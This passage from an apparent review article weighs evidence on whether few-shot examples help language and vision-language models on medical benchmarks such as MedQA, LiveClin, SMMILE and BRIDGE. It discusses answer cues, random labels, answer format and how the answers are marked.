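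Random examples lowered the score by about half a point on average. o1-preview with no examples did better on MedQA than GPT-4 with Medprompt, which combined retrieved examples, written-out reasoning and voting. The researchers concluded that in-context learning may no longer be an effective way to steer such models.

They also tried a longer task description, with instructions to think thoroughly and return only a letter. It did better than random examples on all six sets and never lowered the score. One would expect this under the second view, because a model that understands instructions can get from a description what it would otherwise have to infer from examples.

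The Japanese exam is a partial exception because it was the only set on which random examples helped. It was also the only one that the researchers could date to after the end of o1-preview's training data. If a model remembers a question from training, examples add nothing, so old exams could make few-shot gains look too small. But the gain on the Japanese exam was 1.2 points, or about three of its 275 questions.

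Near-perfect scores are a more serious difficulty. Let a be the zero-shot accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that the examples correct, and w the share of right answers that they spoil. Then

few-shot gain = r × (1 − a) − w × a

Suppose, using invented numbers, that examples correct 20% of a model's mistakes and spoil 2% of its right answers. A model that starts at 50% gains 9 points. A model that starts at 94.9%, as o1-preview did on MedQA, loses 0.9 points, even though the examples correct the same share of its mistakes. It has few mistakes left to correct, and some of those may be due to flawed questions. Nori and colleagues point out that Google researchers had found wrong answer keys, missing information and ambiguities in a small but notable part of MedQA, and that o1-preview may have reached the highest score the dataset allows.

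o1-preview still had a little room to improve, since a majority vote over 15 runs raised its MedQA score by 1.1 points and also improved its score on every other set. On MedMCQA, where almost a fifth of its answers were wrong, random examples made no difference. Even so, benchmarks on which a model already gets 19 out of 20 questions right are poor tests of whether it can use examples.

Later work outside medicine avoids this problem by using harder questions. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five open reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, on competition mathematics and a set of very difficult science questions. The researchers retrieved demonstrations that were relevant to each problem and contained long worked solutions. The models did worse with these demonstrations than without them. The DeepSeek models had trained on solutions in the same style, so an unfamiliar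 style of reasoning can't fully explain the result. The paper also looks for ways to make such demonstrations useful, so it doesn't conclude that reasoning models can't learn from examples.

One possible cause is that a model copies the length of the reasoning in its examples. The AliceAI team found that demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, and switched to zero-shot prompts for those problems. Nori and colleagues suggest instead that several similar examples may have confused o1-preview. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning also help newer models less than they helped older ones, and can do harm on some tasks, according to the literature review in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026).

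### A benchmark with room to improve

LiveClin is the best test in medicine of whether a ceiling explains the flat results. It contains 6,605 questions about 1,407 cases, drawn from reports that medical journals published in the first half of 2025. An AI system wrote the questions and 239 physicians checked them. Each case follows one patient from the first visit through diagnosis and treatment, often with scans or tables of results. Every question has ten options, and the prompt includes the model's earlier answers from the same case. A case counts as correct only if the model answers all of its questions correctly. By this measure, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 26 models, at 35.7%.

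Wang and colleagues then added one or three examples from the same medical domain as the question. They report results for nine models, but not for o3.

| Model | Zero-shot | One example | Three examples | Change with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35.8% | 35.1% | −0.4 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 34.4% | 34.7% | 34.9% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 33.1% | 32.9% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.8% | 31.5% | 32.3% | +0.5 |
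| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3% | 27.0% | 27.9% | +0.6 |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 20.1% | 18.4% | 18.0% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 17.2% | 17.4% | 17.0% | −0.2 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 15.6% | 14.6% | 13.5% | −2.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 9.2% | 8.0% | 5.7% | −3.5 |

The scores of the six general models changed by at most 0.8 points, and their average change with three examples was almost zero. Some of this is noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 33.2% and 33.9% in three identical runs without examples, so its 32.9% with three examples is barely a decline. One row may be mislabeled, because the paper elsewhere gives 17.2% as the score of a smaller Qwen model, but that wouldn't change the pattern.

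A ceiling does not explain these results. If examples corrected a fifth of the cases that GPT-5 got wrong and caused it to miss 2% of the ones it got right, its score would rise by about 12 points. The remaining questions can also be answered, since the most senior physicians did better than every model on a sample of 100 cases.

The strict scoring makes the models look worse than they are. A case has 4.7 questions on average, so if mistakes were independent, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would complete only about 35% of the cases. But strict scoring also makes the flat result more convincing. Under the same assumption, a one-point gain in question accuracy would raise the case score by about two points, so an effect on single questions should have been easier to see.

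Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the small gain. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from the period its training data covered, and almost 10 points lower on later cases. The few-shot trial used the later cases, which the models had less chance to memorise.

The three medical models all got worse, and HuatuoGPT-Vision lost more than a third of its score. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the prompts had become longer than most of those the models saw in training. That is plausible, since open medical models also made most of their mistakes near the end of a case, when the prompt is longest. The researchers didn't test prompts padded with irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't tell whether the length or the content of the examples lowered the scores.

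GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before answering, so LiveClin partly replicates the o1-preview result on newer models and harder questions. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

These results fit the second view's prediction of a small gain better than its explanation that strong models need no examples. A model that fails on almost two thirds of the cases does need help. It presumably understands what a ten-option question asks but lacks the knowledge or judgement to answer it, and three other cases from the same domain don't supply that. Cancer alone makes up about a fifth of LiveClin, and a case of bone cancer is not much help with the treatment of leukaemia. SMMILE likewise warns that examples from the right specialty may still not demonstrate the task.

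### What these tests leave out

Critics can reply that all these medical results come from multiple-choice questions, where examples can add less because the answer options are already listed. Both papers from Nori's group mention the multiple-choice format as a limitation.

Exam questions can reveal much more than the format. The version of GPT-4 that Nori and colleagues tested could not process images, yet with no examples it correctly answered 68% of the self-assessment questions that referred to an image or chart. One question described a man with a ten-year history of heartburn after late meals and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right cause from the history alone. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) compared multiple-choice questions with written answers and ranked lists, and concluded that stronger commercial models and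 medical models rely more than smaller open models on cues from the format to recall what they know. The models that seem to need no examples may therefore benefit most from having the options listed.

The Med-PaLM work offers a rare comparison between health questions asked by the public and multiple-choice questions. On the public's questions, clinicians judged only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers to be in line with scientific consensus, even with clinician-selected demonstrations in the prompt. Singhal and colleagues then had five clinicians write example answers and used 40 of them to train a small set of numbers that go in front of every prompt. About 93% of the answers from the resulting model, Med-PaLM, agreed with the consensus. When they tried the same method on multiple-choice questions, again with examples written by clinicians, the model scored 67.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.6%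 without it.

This was training, not in-context learning, so it doesn't prove that the same 40 answers would have worked as demonstrations. But it shows that expert-written examples can make a large difference to free-text answers without changing an exam score. The model may have learned mostly how to write a good answer. The share of answers that left out important information fell from 47.2% to 15.1%, while the share containing something wrong or inappropriate rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%.

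Nori and colleagues left these public health questions out of their GPT-4 study because marking long answers takes so much expert work. Their finding that expert selection makes no difference therefore applies only to the kind of question where selection was least likely to matter. Examples can also help models that reason before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, one such model, gained 7.2 points from five random examples on the clinical text tasks that Wu and colleagues collected.

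The other part of the reply, that none of these tests used examples written for the individual query, is true. But SMMILE did use such examples, and most models still did worse with them than without them when the options were listed. In the open-ended version, several models gained a lot. The second view is therefore well supported for multiple-choice exams, where neither random nor expert examples have helped strong models much. It has much less support where a model must write its own answer or apply a labelling rule that the prompt doesn't state.

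## Third view: the gain reflects answer format and answer cues

The larger few-shot gains in medicine occur on open-ended questions. Supporters of the third view think answer format and answer cues account for most of these gains. If so, few-shot scores can be too high as well as too low. A model that has only learned to phrase a plausible guess may seem to have learned to read a scan.

On this view, demonstrations with wrong answers should help almost as much as those with correct answers. The gain should disappear once the zero-shot prompt also lists the possible answers, and removing the images from the demonstrations should make little difference.

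### Demonstrations with wrong answers

In 2022, Min and colleagues tested the first of these predictions on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the permitted set, so a positive sentence might be labeled "negative". Random labels typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

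They also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept between 92% and 100% of the gain they got from correct labels. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification tasks lost nearly 10% but still did better than with no demonstrations. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the demonstrations' text with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When the models had to produce the label themselves, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Performance evidently depended on having the right kind of text and the right set of labels, and much less on whether each label fitted its text.

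These models are long obsolete, and later studies have qualified the result. Random-label experiments are easy to confuse with flipped-label ones. With random labels, researchers still count the true answer as correct. With flipped labels, they swap the labels consistently and count the swapped answer as correct, so a model can succeed only by learning the new rule from the demonstrations.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that accuracy fell significantly when all the demonstrations were wrong, and that every model tested, including some with only about 1.3 billion parameters, could learn flipped labels to some extent. This is easy to achieve, because a model that gives ordinary answers scores poorly under the flipped rule and has a lot of room to improve. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared correct with inverted labels and concluded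 that small models cannot flip their labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the task was to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models given only demonstrations struggled severely, while models with extra training on the task did much better.

A clinic could easily create a flipped-label task by accident if it graded urgency from 1 to 5 with 5 as the most urgent, the reverse of the common emergency scales. A model that takes only the set of labels from its demonstrations would grade the sickest patients 1, which would put them last in the queue.

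These studies mainly used general language tasks, not medical exam questions or patients' records. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) adds that earlier work often confused whether a demonstration is correct with whether a correct demonstration is still useful after rewording.

### Listing the possible answers

SMMILE, in which clinicians wrote the demonstrations for each query, allows a test of the second prediction. In 69 of its 111 problems, at least one demonstration has exactly the same answer as the query. This explains why picking one of the demonstrations' answers at random scores as high as 27.86. Always picking the most common answer scores 26.30.

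These baselines show how much the cue is worth, but they don't prove that the models use it. A model that scores below the random picker uses the cue poorly, if at all. GPT-4o's score of 49.88 is too high for random copying to explain.

In the more informative closed-ended version, Rabow and colleagues listed the answer options from the demonstrations in both the zero-shot and the few-shot test. This raised the average zero-shot score of the 15 models by 17.5 points, from 23.8 to 41.3, whereas demonstrations added 6.7 points in the open-ended version. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no access to the images, went from 5.3 to 38.6. Part of the rise is luck, since picking at random scores 36.30 in this format. Still, knowing the possible answers clearly helps a lot on these problems, and in the open-ended version only the few-shot prompt supplied them.

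Once both prompts listed the options, the gain disappeared, and demonstrations lowered the average score by 7.3 points, from 41.3 to 34.0. Eleven of the 15 models got worse, and LLaVA-Med stayed at zero. Only GPT-4o (9.1 points), Qwen2.5-VL-7B (6.8) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2.4) improved. Nine models scored below the random picker with demonstrations, but only LLaVA-Med did without them.

The researchers repeated the test on SMMILE++, which presents many of the same problems with the demonstrations in different orders. The average change over 14 models was −7.6 points. Again, three models improved, but only Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved both times.

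This is mostly what one would expect if the open-ended gain came largely from answer cues. But if cues were the only factor, demonstrations would have no effect when the options are already listed. Instead, they lowered the score by 7 points, so something else about the few-shot prompt must have done harm.

Long prompts with several images may explain some of the losses. In captioning tests by dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (*What do vision-language models see in the context*, 2025), LLaVA v1.5, which was trained on single images with their texts, scored zero once the prompt contained eight or more demonstrations. Two versions of LLaVA v1.5 lost 18 and 14 points in SMMILE's closed-ended test. Format failures must also have played a part, because a score of exactly zero, like LLaVA-Med's, is far worse than guessing and suggests unusable replies.

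Neither explanation fits Llama 3.3 70B very well. Its prompt contained no images and only a few short questions and answers, yet its score fell from 38.6 to 28.0. The model may have favored answers that appeared often or late in the demonstrations. In that case, the cues that helped in the open-ended version lowered its score in the closed one.

Demonstrations don't always lower closed-ended scores on medical images. *MedICL* reports gains over the best zero-shot competitor of 7 to 14 points on the closed questions of VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, and 11 to 14 on the open-ended ones. But the system also compares answers from several sets of demonstrations and tries again when they conflict, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole gain. Its developers do agree with the third view that badly matched demonstrations teach "the wrong answering style".

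### Moving the matching example

If a model copies answers, the position of the matching demonstration may matter. Rabow and colleagues tested this with nine models on the 69 problems where a demonstration shares the query's answer. They changed only the order of the demonstrations, so the medical content of the prompt stayed the same. Scores were up to 71 points higher when the matching demonstration came last. All nine models scored lower when it came first, by up to 47 points.

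A simple model helps to interpret the 71 points. Let c be the share of queries on which the model just repeats the last answer, and b its accuracy on the rest. Then

score with the match last = c + (1 − c) × b

score with the match elsewhere = (1 − c) × b

The difference is c. On this reading, the most affected model repeated the last answer on about 71% of queries. For a model that had learned the task, c would be near zero.

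The reading may be too harsh. A demonstration with the same answer usually shows the same disease, so it is also the most useful case to learn from. A model that compares the images and gives the most weight to the latest case would show the same pattern. But copying looks more likely in earlier work that dos Santos and colleagues cite, where two other image-reading models tended to repeat the most recent answers even when earlier demonstrations were closer to the query.

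The order of the examples can matter more than anything the clinicians wrote in them. A few-shot score measured with only one order therefore partly reflects where the right answer happened to be placed.

### Clinicians and the model judge

The way free-text answers are marked can also inflate the gain. The judge for SMMILE, Llama 3.3 70B, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, but not the image. Five clinicians also marked the replies, with two marking each reply, and they agreed with each other at least 98.2% of the time.

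| How the answers were marked | Mean score, zero-shot | Mean score, few-shot | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | below 3.7 | 16.0 | more than +12 |
| Model judge | 23.8 | 30.5 | +6.7 |
| Clinicians | 24.4 | 28.6 | +4.2 |
| Options listed (closed-ended) | 41.3 | 34.0 | −7.3 |

The first three rows cover the same open-ended task, and the measured gain shrinks as the marking depends less on wording. Exact match gives credit only for the reference's phrasing, which a model is unlikely to produce without examples. When clinicians marked the answers for correctness, the gain was a little over 4 points.

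Without demonstrations, the judge and the clinicians gave almost the same average score. With demonstrations in the prompt, the judge gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B 41.8 and the clinicians gave it 32.4; for the 72B version, the scores were 42.6 and 31.5. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the judge is too lenient toward replies that match the examples in format and phrasing. For instance, if the correct answer is "Epidural hematoma, left", the judge may accept "Subdural hematoma, left", although the bleeding is in a different place. A stronger judge may not solve this, since GPT-4o's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with Llama's on a sample of six models.

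For some models, the clinicians' scores showed a larger gain than the judge's. LLaVA-NeXT gained 19.8 points by the clinicians' scores and 12.2 by the judge's, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 5.0 by the clinicians' scores and lost 1.0 by the judge's. With 111 problems, the 2.5-point difference between the two average gains is also weak evidence, although it is in the direction the third view predicts. Ten of the 15 models improved even by the clinicians' scores. The open-ended gain is therefore probably smaller than the published figure, but the judge's leniency doesn't account for all of it.

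### Examples that push a model toward option A

Answer cues can also lower a score. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan gave 4,183 MedMCQA questions to the small model MedGemma-4B. It answered 47.6% correctly with no examples and 35.7% with three. The answer letters it chose explain the drop.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 32.2% | 25.1% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
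| MedGemma's choices, zero-shot | 45.9% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| MedGemma's choices, three examples | 76.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |

MedGemma already favoured option A without examples, and adding them made it choose A three times out of four. A program that picked letters in the same proportions without reading the questions would score 27.2% zero-shot and 30.0% few-shot. By that measure, reading the questions added about 20 points to MedGemma's score without examples and only 6 with them.

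The examples can't have removed any medical knowledge, because they don't change the model's weights. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested the model using the probability it gave each of the four letters instead of its written answer. Taking the most probable letter scored 51.8%, apparently with no examples in the prompt, and the preference for A almost disappeared. The study doesn't report whether the probabilities stay as accurate when the examples are present.

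Almost all of the loss comes from readable right answers changing to readable wrong ones, since unreadable answers made up less than 2.5% in every condition. Prompt length is an unlikely cause because three exam questions make a short prompt.

The answers to the three examples are the obvious possible cause of the gain. Three examples can't cover four letters, and if two or three of them had the answer A, the model may have chosen A more often. The study describes a version with equal numbers of each letter, which would have tested this, but reports no result for it. It also describes the three examples as "curated" in one place and randomly sampled in another.

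Some of its other figures are hard to reconcile. Shuffling the answer options cut accuracy to 27.3% in one experiment, but accuracy averaged 45.1% across four orders in another experiment, which used 1,000 questions. The result is a clear case of demonstrations hiding knowledge, but it comes from one small model and needs to be replicated.

### Whether models look at the images

If demonstrations supply only wording and likely answers, as the third view holds, their images should hardly matter for questions about pictures. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this outside medicine.

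dos Santos and colleagues gave seven models captioned photographs before asking for a caption of a new one. Then they blacked out the photographs and kept the captions. Most models did about as well as before. The result partly reflects the choice of demonstrations, because the researchers had selected photographs that looked like the query. Their captions already came close to a correct answer, so a model could do well by adapting the text.

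*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied the source of the demonstrations. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the same dataset as the query. Adding demonstrations from another dataset with the same kind of task brought little or no improvement, and sometimes lowered accuracy. A model that had learned how to answer questions about pictures should have benefited from both. Answer style is one difference between datasets, and the scoring required an exact match, so a correct two-word answer could be marked wrong if the reference answer was one word.

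The same researchers found a format effect in newer models that reason before answering. LLaVA-CoT scored 84.8% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, after eight demonstrations that gave only the answers. It scored 90.5% when the eight demonstrations also contained reasoning in the model's usual layout, but 92.8% with only one such demonstration, so the better format mostly reduced the accuracy lost by adding demonstrations.

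The results change when the task can't be done without the images. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary image questions with seven tasks whose rule is visible only in the demonstrations' pictures. In one of these tasks, the model must work out that the answer is the product of the two numbers a clock's hands point to. The scores below are for Qwen2-VL.

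| Prompt | Ordinary image questions (VQAv2) | Tasks that need the images |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Four demonstrations, text only | 78.7% | 41.0% |
| Four demonstrations with images | 79.1% | 77.7% |

Neither the text nor the images of the demonstrations made any real difference on ordinary questions. On the special tasks, the images added almost 37 points for Qwen2-VL and about 13 and 17 points for two other models. Qwen2-VL can evidently learn from pictures in its prompt, but standard benchmarks don't require it to.

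Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind*, compared text and image versions of the same task. The model has to find the odd one out in a group of shapes, and only the demonstrations show whether colour or shape counts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.8% on the text version and 45.2% on the image version with no demonstrations. Four demonstrations raised these scores to 88.4% and 63.6%. So the model learned the rule from images too, but much less reliably.

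Wang and Li then forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the images, and its few-shot accuracy fell to the zero-shot level. They conclude that the gain depends on attention to the right part of each image. However, if the change also made the model worse at processing the query, some of the loss did not come from the demonstrations.

Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 38 tasks of this kind in *TwinICL*. Each input is a row of simple shapes, given either as words or as a picture, and a hidden rule turns it into the answer, for example by reversing the row. With 16 demonstrations, six open models scored on average 20 points lower with pictures than with words. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on five of the harder tasks.

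| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Shapes as words | Shapes as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated, no demonstrations | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Rule stated, plus 16 inputs without answers | 100.0% | 65.8% |
| Rule stated, plus 16 full demonstrations | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| 16 demonstrations, rule not stated | 67.8% | 59.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to find the shared rule | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| The same, with reasoning switched on | 100.0% | 99.0% |

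The second row is relevant to SMMILE's closed-ended losses. GPT-5.4 already had the rule, yet adding 16 pictures lowered its score by 15 points, so extra images can hurt performance even when the prompt contains no misleading answers. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved in the same comparison.

The last row is a serious problem for a strong version of the third view. The rules are arbitrary, and a model can't reverse a new row of seven shapes by copying an earlier answer or its format. GPT-5.4 still worked out the rules from the demonstrations almost perfectly, once it was told to look for them and could reason before answering. With the same help, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached only 61.8% on the pictures, but 97.0% when captions named the shapes. Its main difficulty was recognizing the shapes, and a similar difficulty may limit what a model can learn from a set of X-rays.

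*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence of real learning. The researchers showed models misleading images, such as a three-legged peacock, and asked how many legs were visible. Models often answer "two" because they have learned that birds have two legs. The researchers balanced the answers in the demonstrations where possible, so that no answer was more common than the others. Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2 points on misleading images and by 2.9 points on normal ones. Learning the answer format should have helped equally on both.

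The comparison is imperfect. Accuracy on normal images was already near its ceiling, and the demonstrations included misleading images, so a model could have learned to expect something odd. On the counting task, accuracy on normal images did fall by 6.3 points. The smaller Qwen models had smaller, more evenly spread gains, and the researchers think these models mostly learned the format. The third view may therefore describe small models better than large ones.

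### Whether learning the format counts

Defenders of few-shot testing can accept much of this and still argue that learning a clinic's answer format is useful in itself. A hospital that needs one of five urgency codes can't use a paragraph, even if its medical reasoning is sound. If two examples make the model return a code, the system is more useful to the people who run it.

A model's score on medical questions can depend heavily on the answer format. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) asked models for either one short answer or a ranked list. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 49.2% of the questions when asked for one answer and included it for 68.5% when asked for a list. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, rose from 3.8% to 35.7%. A list gives a model more chances to be right, so the rise isn't all due to format. The researchers argue that lists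 suit clinical work better, since doctors consider several diagnoses and may trust a single wrong one too readily. They set the format with instructions and did not test whether demonstrations would work better.

The reply works for answer format and for the set of labels a clinic uses, because both carry over to the next patient. Label frequency is also legitimate information if the demonstrations are a fair sample of the clinic's cases. The reply fails when a demonstration shares the query's answer only because its writer knew that answer, since no one will know the next patient's diagnosis in advance.

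A hospital can also describe its format in words, and o1-preview did better with a longer task description than with random examples. The fair comparison for a few-shot prompt is therefore a zero-shot prompt that states the format and lists the labels. SMMILE's closed-ended version comes close to that comparison, and most models did better on it without the examples.

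## Which tasks and models benefit from examples

Examples can help only if they give the model information about the task that it lacks. They usually have little to add on exam questions, but a local labelling rule, such as recording every drug with its dose but without its route, is hard to guess without an example. If few-shot gains depend on this difference, each of the three views may be right about the tasks its supporters tested and wrong about others.

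### Five random examples on clinical text

The broadest evidence comes from BRIDGE, in which Wu and colleagues ran 95 models on 87 tasks, 68 based on hospital notes or case reports and 19 on online consultations. For each dataset, they drew five examples at random from outside the test set and gave every model the same five. The result on any single task therefore depends on one draw, but lucky and unlucky draws should largely cancel out over 87 tasks.

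With the examples, 91 of the 95 models improved, 64 of them by more than 20% relative to their zero-shot score. The average gain was about 8 points. The last column below gives the share of replies that the marking scripts could read, before and after adding examples.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Gain | Readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 53.4 | +8.6 | 98.9% → 99.7% |
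| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 | +8.4 | 99.2% → 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | +7.2 | 99.3% → 99.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 | +11.7 | 99.4% → 99.7% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40.8 | 52.0 | +11.2 | 99.1% → 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.2 | 39.0 | +1.8 | 97.7% → 98.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 21.3 | 15.5 | −5.8 | 88.3% → 66.9% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 14.2 | 33.1 | +18.9 | 56.1% → 95.7% |

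So random examples can improve on zero-shot, at least on clinical text. This is still consistent with the more careful version of the first view, that small gains come from pools that mix many tasks. In BRIDGE, every example shows the same task as the query, so even a random draw is relevant. We can't tell from these results whether five examples picked by a clinician would have worked better.

The nine models with the highest zero-shot scores all gained at least 7 points from examples, which is evidence against the idea that strong models don't need them. Room to improve can't fully explain these gains, because LiveClin left just as much room and general models gained almost nothing there.

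Models gain less from examples when they reason before answering. Wu and colleagues tested eight sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from 2025, with reasoning switched on and off. Five examples added 10.6 points on average with reasoning off and 5.8 with it on. Reasoning raised the zero-shot score by 4.1 points, but once the prompt contained examples, the models scored slightly lower with reasoning on than with it off. Reasoning apparently provides part of the benefit of examples, though not all of it. Telling models to reason step by step, without examples, helped only 11 of the 95 models, and only slightly.

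The newest models in the comparison, two versions of Qwen3-Next from September 2025, still benefited from examples. The version trained to reason gained 7.0 points and the other gained 10.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released a month earlier, hardly gained at all.

Examples helped more on some tasks than on others. Wu and colleagues report that they helped substantially with information extraction, where a model has to find every symptom or drug in a note and often record details such as severity or timing. They suggest that examples clarify definitions and criteria that the instruction leaves vague. The best zero-shot score was 49.4 for finding and labelling medical terms and 31.8 when the model also had to record details. Zero-shot scores were much higher on tasks with a short list of clearly defined answers, reaching 70.9 for classifying texts and 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows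 from another.

The overall score is an average over tasks, so large gains on a minority of them could produce most of the overall gain. In an invented example, if 30 of the 87 tasks gained 25 points each and the rest gained nothing, the overall gain would be 8.6 points.

Scores for clinical coding, the task of assigning standard codes, stayed low even with examples. The best zero-shot score was 9.9, and scores with examples were around 15. Five examples can show what a code looks like and how many to assign, but they can't make up for a model's missing knowledge of the thousands of codes in use. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation for the low scores.

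### How much of the gain is format

Fixing unreadable replies can explain only a small part of the gain that strong models get from examples. If 0.7% of DeepSeek-R1's zero-shot replies were unreadable, making them all readable could add at most about 0.7 points, but the model gained 7.2. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the limit is about 0.6 of the 11.7 points gained.

For weaker models, a rough estimate is possible. Let v₀ and v₁ be the shares of readable replies without and with examples, and s₀ the zero-shot score. If the newly readable replies are about as good as the ones that were readable before, then

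gain from readability ≈ (v₁ − v₀) × s₀ / v₀

For OpenBioLLM 8B, this gives 10 points, a little over half of its gain. The estimate is somewhat too high because, on tasks with a fixed set of labels, Wu and colleagues replaced unreadable replies with random labels, some of which were correct.

The same formula helps explain why four models scored worse with examples. All four were reasoning models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Phi-4-mini-reasoning lost 5.8 points, about 5 of them because more of its replies were unreadable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 2.2 points, but the fall in readable replies alone would have lowered its score by about 4, so its readable answers probably became more accurate. OpenThinker3-7B's score fell by 6.8 points even though more of its replies were readable with examples.

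A readable reply can still break a dataset's labelling conventions. Suppose a letter names ten drugs and the annotators marked only the names. A model that returns all ten names with their doses has found every drug, but under strict matching it scores zero on F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that are extracted. Two examples could raise that score to 100 without adding to the model's medical knowledge. BRIDGE uses F1 for extraction and ROUGE, which measures shared wording with a reference text, for summaries and free-text answers. A model can score higher on both by following the dataset's conventions.

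In BRIDGE, examples produced a large gain even though the zero-shot prompts already described the task, defined the labels and specified the layout of the answer. In SMMILE, the gain disappeared once both prompts listed the possible answers. The BRIDGE examples probably added mostly the labelling rule. Supporters of the third view could claim much of that gain as a format effect in a broad sense, but a hospital that wants its records labelled consistently needs a model to learn the rule.

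Wu and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions short and unoptimised, so a prompt containing the full labelling guidelines might have achieved the same result without examples. Five random examples can also give the model a rough idea of how common each label is. If most patients in a mortality task survive, a model that expects too many deaths can become more accurate just by seeing five survivors.

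### Older models on research papers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models, all from 2023 or earlier, on 12 datasets built mostly from research papers rather than patients' records. In the main tests, each prompt contained zero, one or five examples, and every query in a dataset got the same ones. Averaged over the 12 datasets, five examples added 3.0 points for GPT-4 and 2.4 for GPT-3.5. In BRIDGE, a version of GPT-3.5 gained 8.3 points, which suggests the difference lies more in the tasks than the models.

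The table gives GPT-4's scores on eight of the datasets. The specialist models are smaller, older models that researchers trained on labelled data for each task.

| Task (dataset) | Zero-shot | One example | Five examples | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chemical names (BC5CDR) | 79.9 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 95.0 |
| Finding disease names (NCBI Disease) | 58.3 | 59.9 | 63.9 | 90.9 |
| Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 32.5 | 33.9 | 37.6 | 73.4 |
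| Drug interactions (DDI2013) | 29.7 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 79.2 |
| Topics in cancer research (HoC) | 71.1 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Topics of Covid papers (LitCovid) | 58.8 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 89.2 |
| Exam questions (MedQA, five options) | 71.6 | 74.4 | 76.5 | 42.0 |
| Questions about abstracts (PubMedQA) | 62.8 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 73.4 |

On the first six tasks, the specialist scores show roughly how much a model can learn from the labels. A simple way to express what five examples achieved is

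share of the gap closed = (few-shot − zero-shot) / (specialist − zero-shot)

With five examples, GPT-4 closed 17% of the gap with the specialist models on disease names, 12% on chemical–protein relations, 6% on drug interactions and on Covid topics, and none on the other two tasks. So even when examples could teach a model a lot about a task, five may teach it very little. The comparison is harsh, because some of the specialist models had more elaborate training than the labelled data alone would allow.

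ChemProt shows why five examples may be too few. The model has to answer with one of five arbitrary codes, such as "CPR:9", or with "false". Five examples can't show all six possible answers, let alone how to tell them apart. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote "SUBSTRATE", a sensible answer that doesn't match the required code. GPT-4 made no such mistakes even without examples, so its 5-point gain didn't come from correcting the answer format.

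LLaMA 2 13B, the weakest model, gained mainly by learning what kind of reply to give. Of the 960 disease names in NCBI Disease, it found 148 without examples and 449 with one. The same example did not change either GPT model's pattern of errors. On the cancer topics, about a third of LLaMA 2's zero-shot replies did not address the task, such as requests for the list of topics. One example eliminated these replies and raised the score from 12.9 to 30.7, but with five examples the score fell to 18.0.

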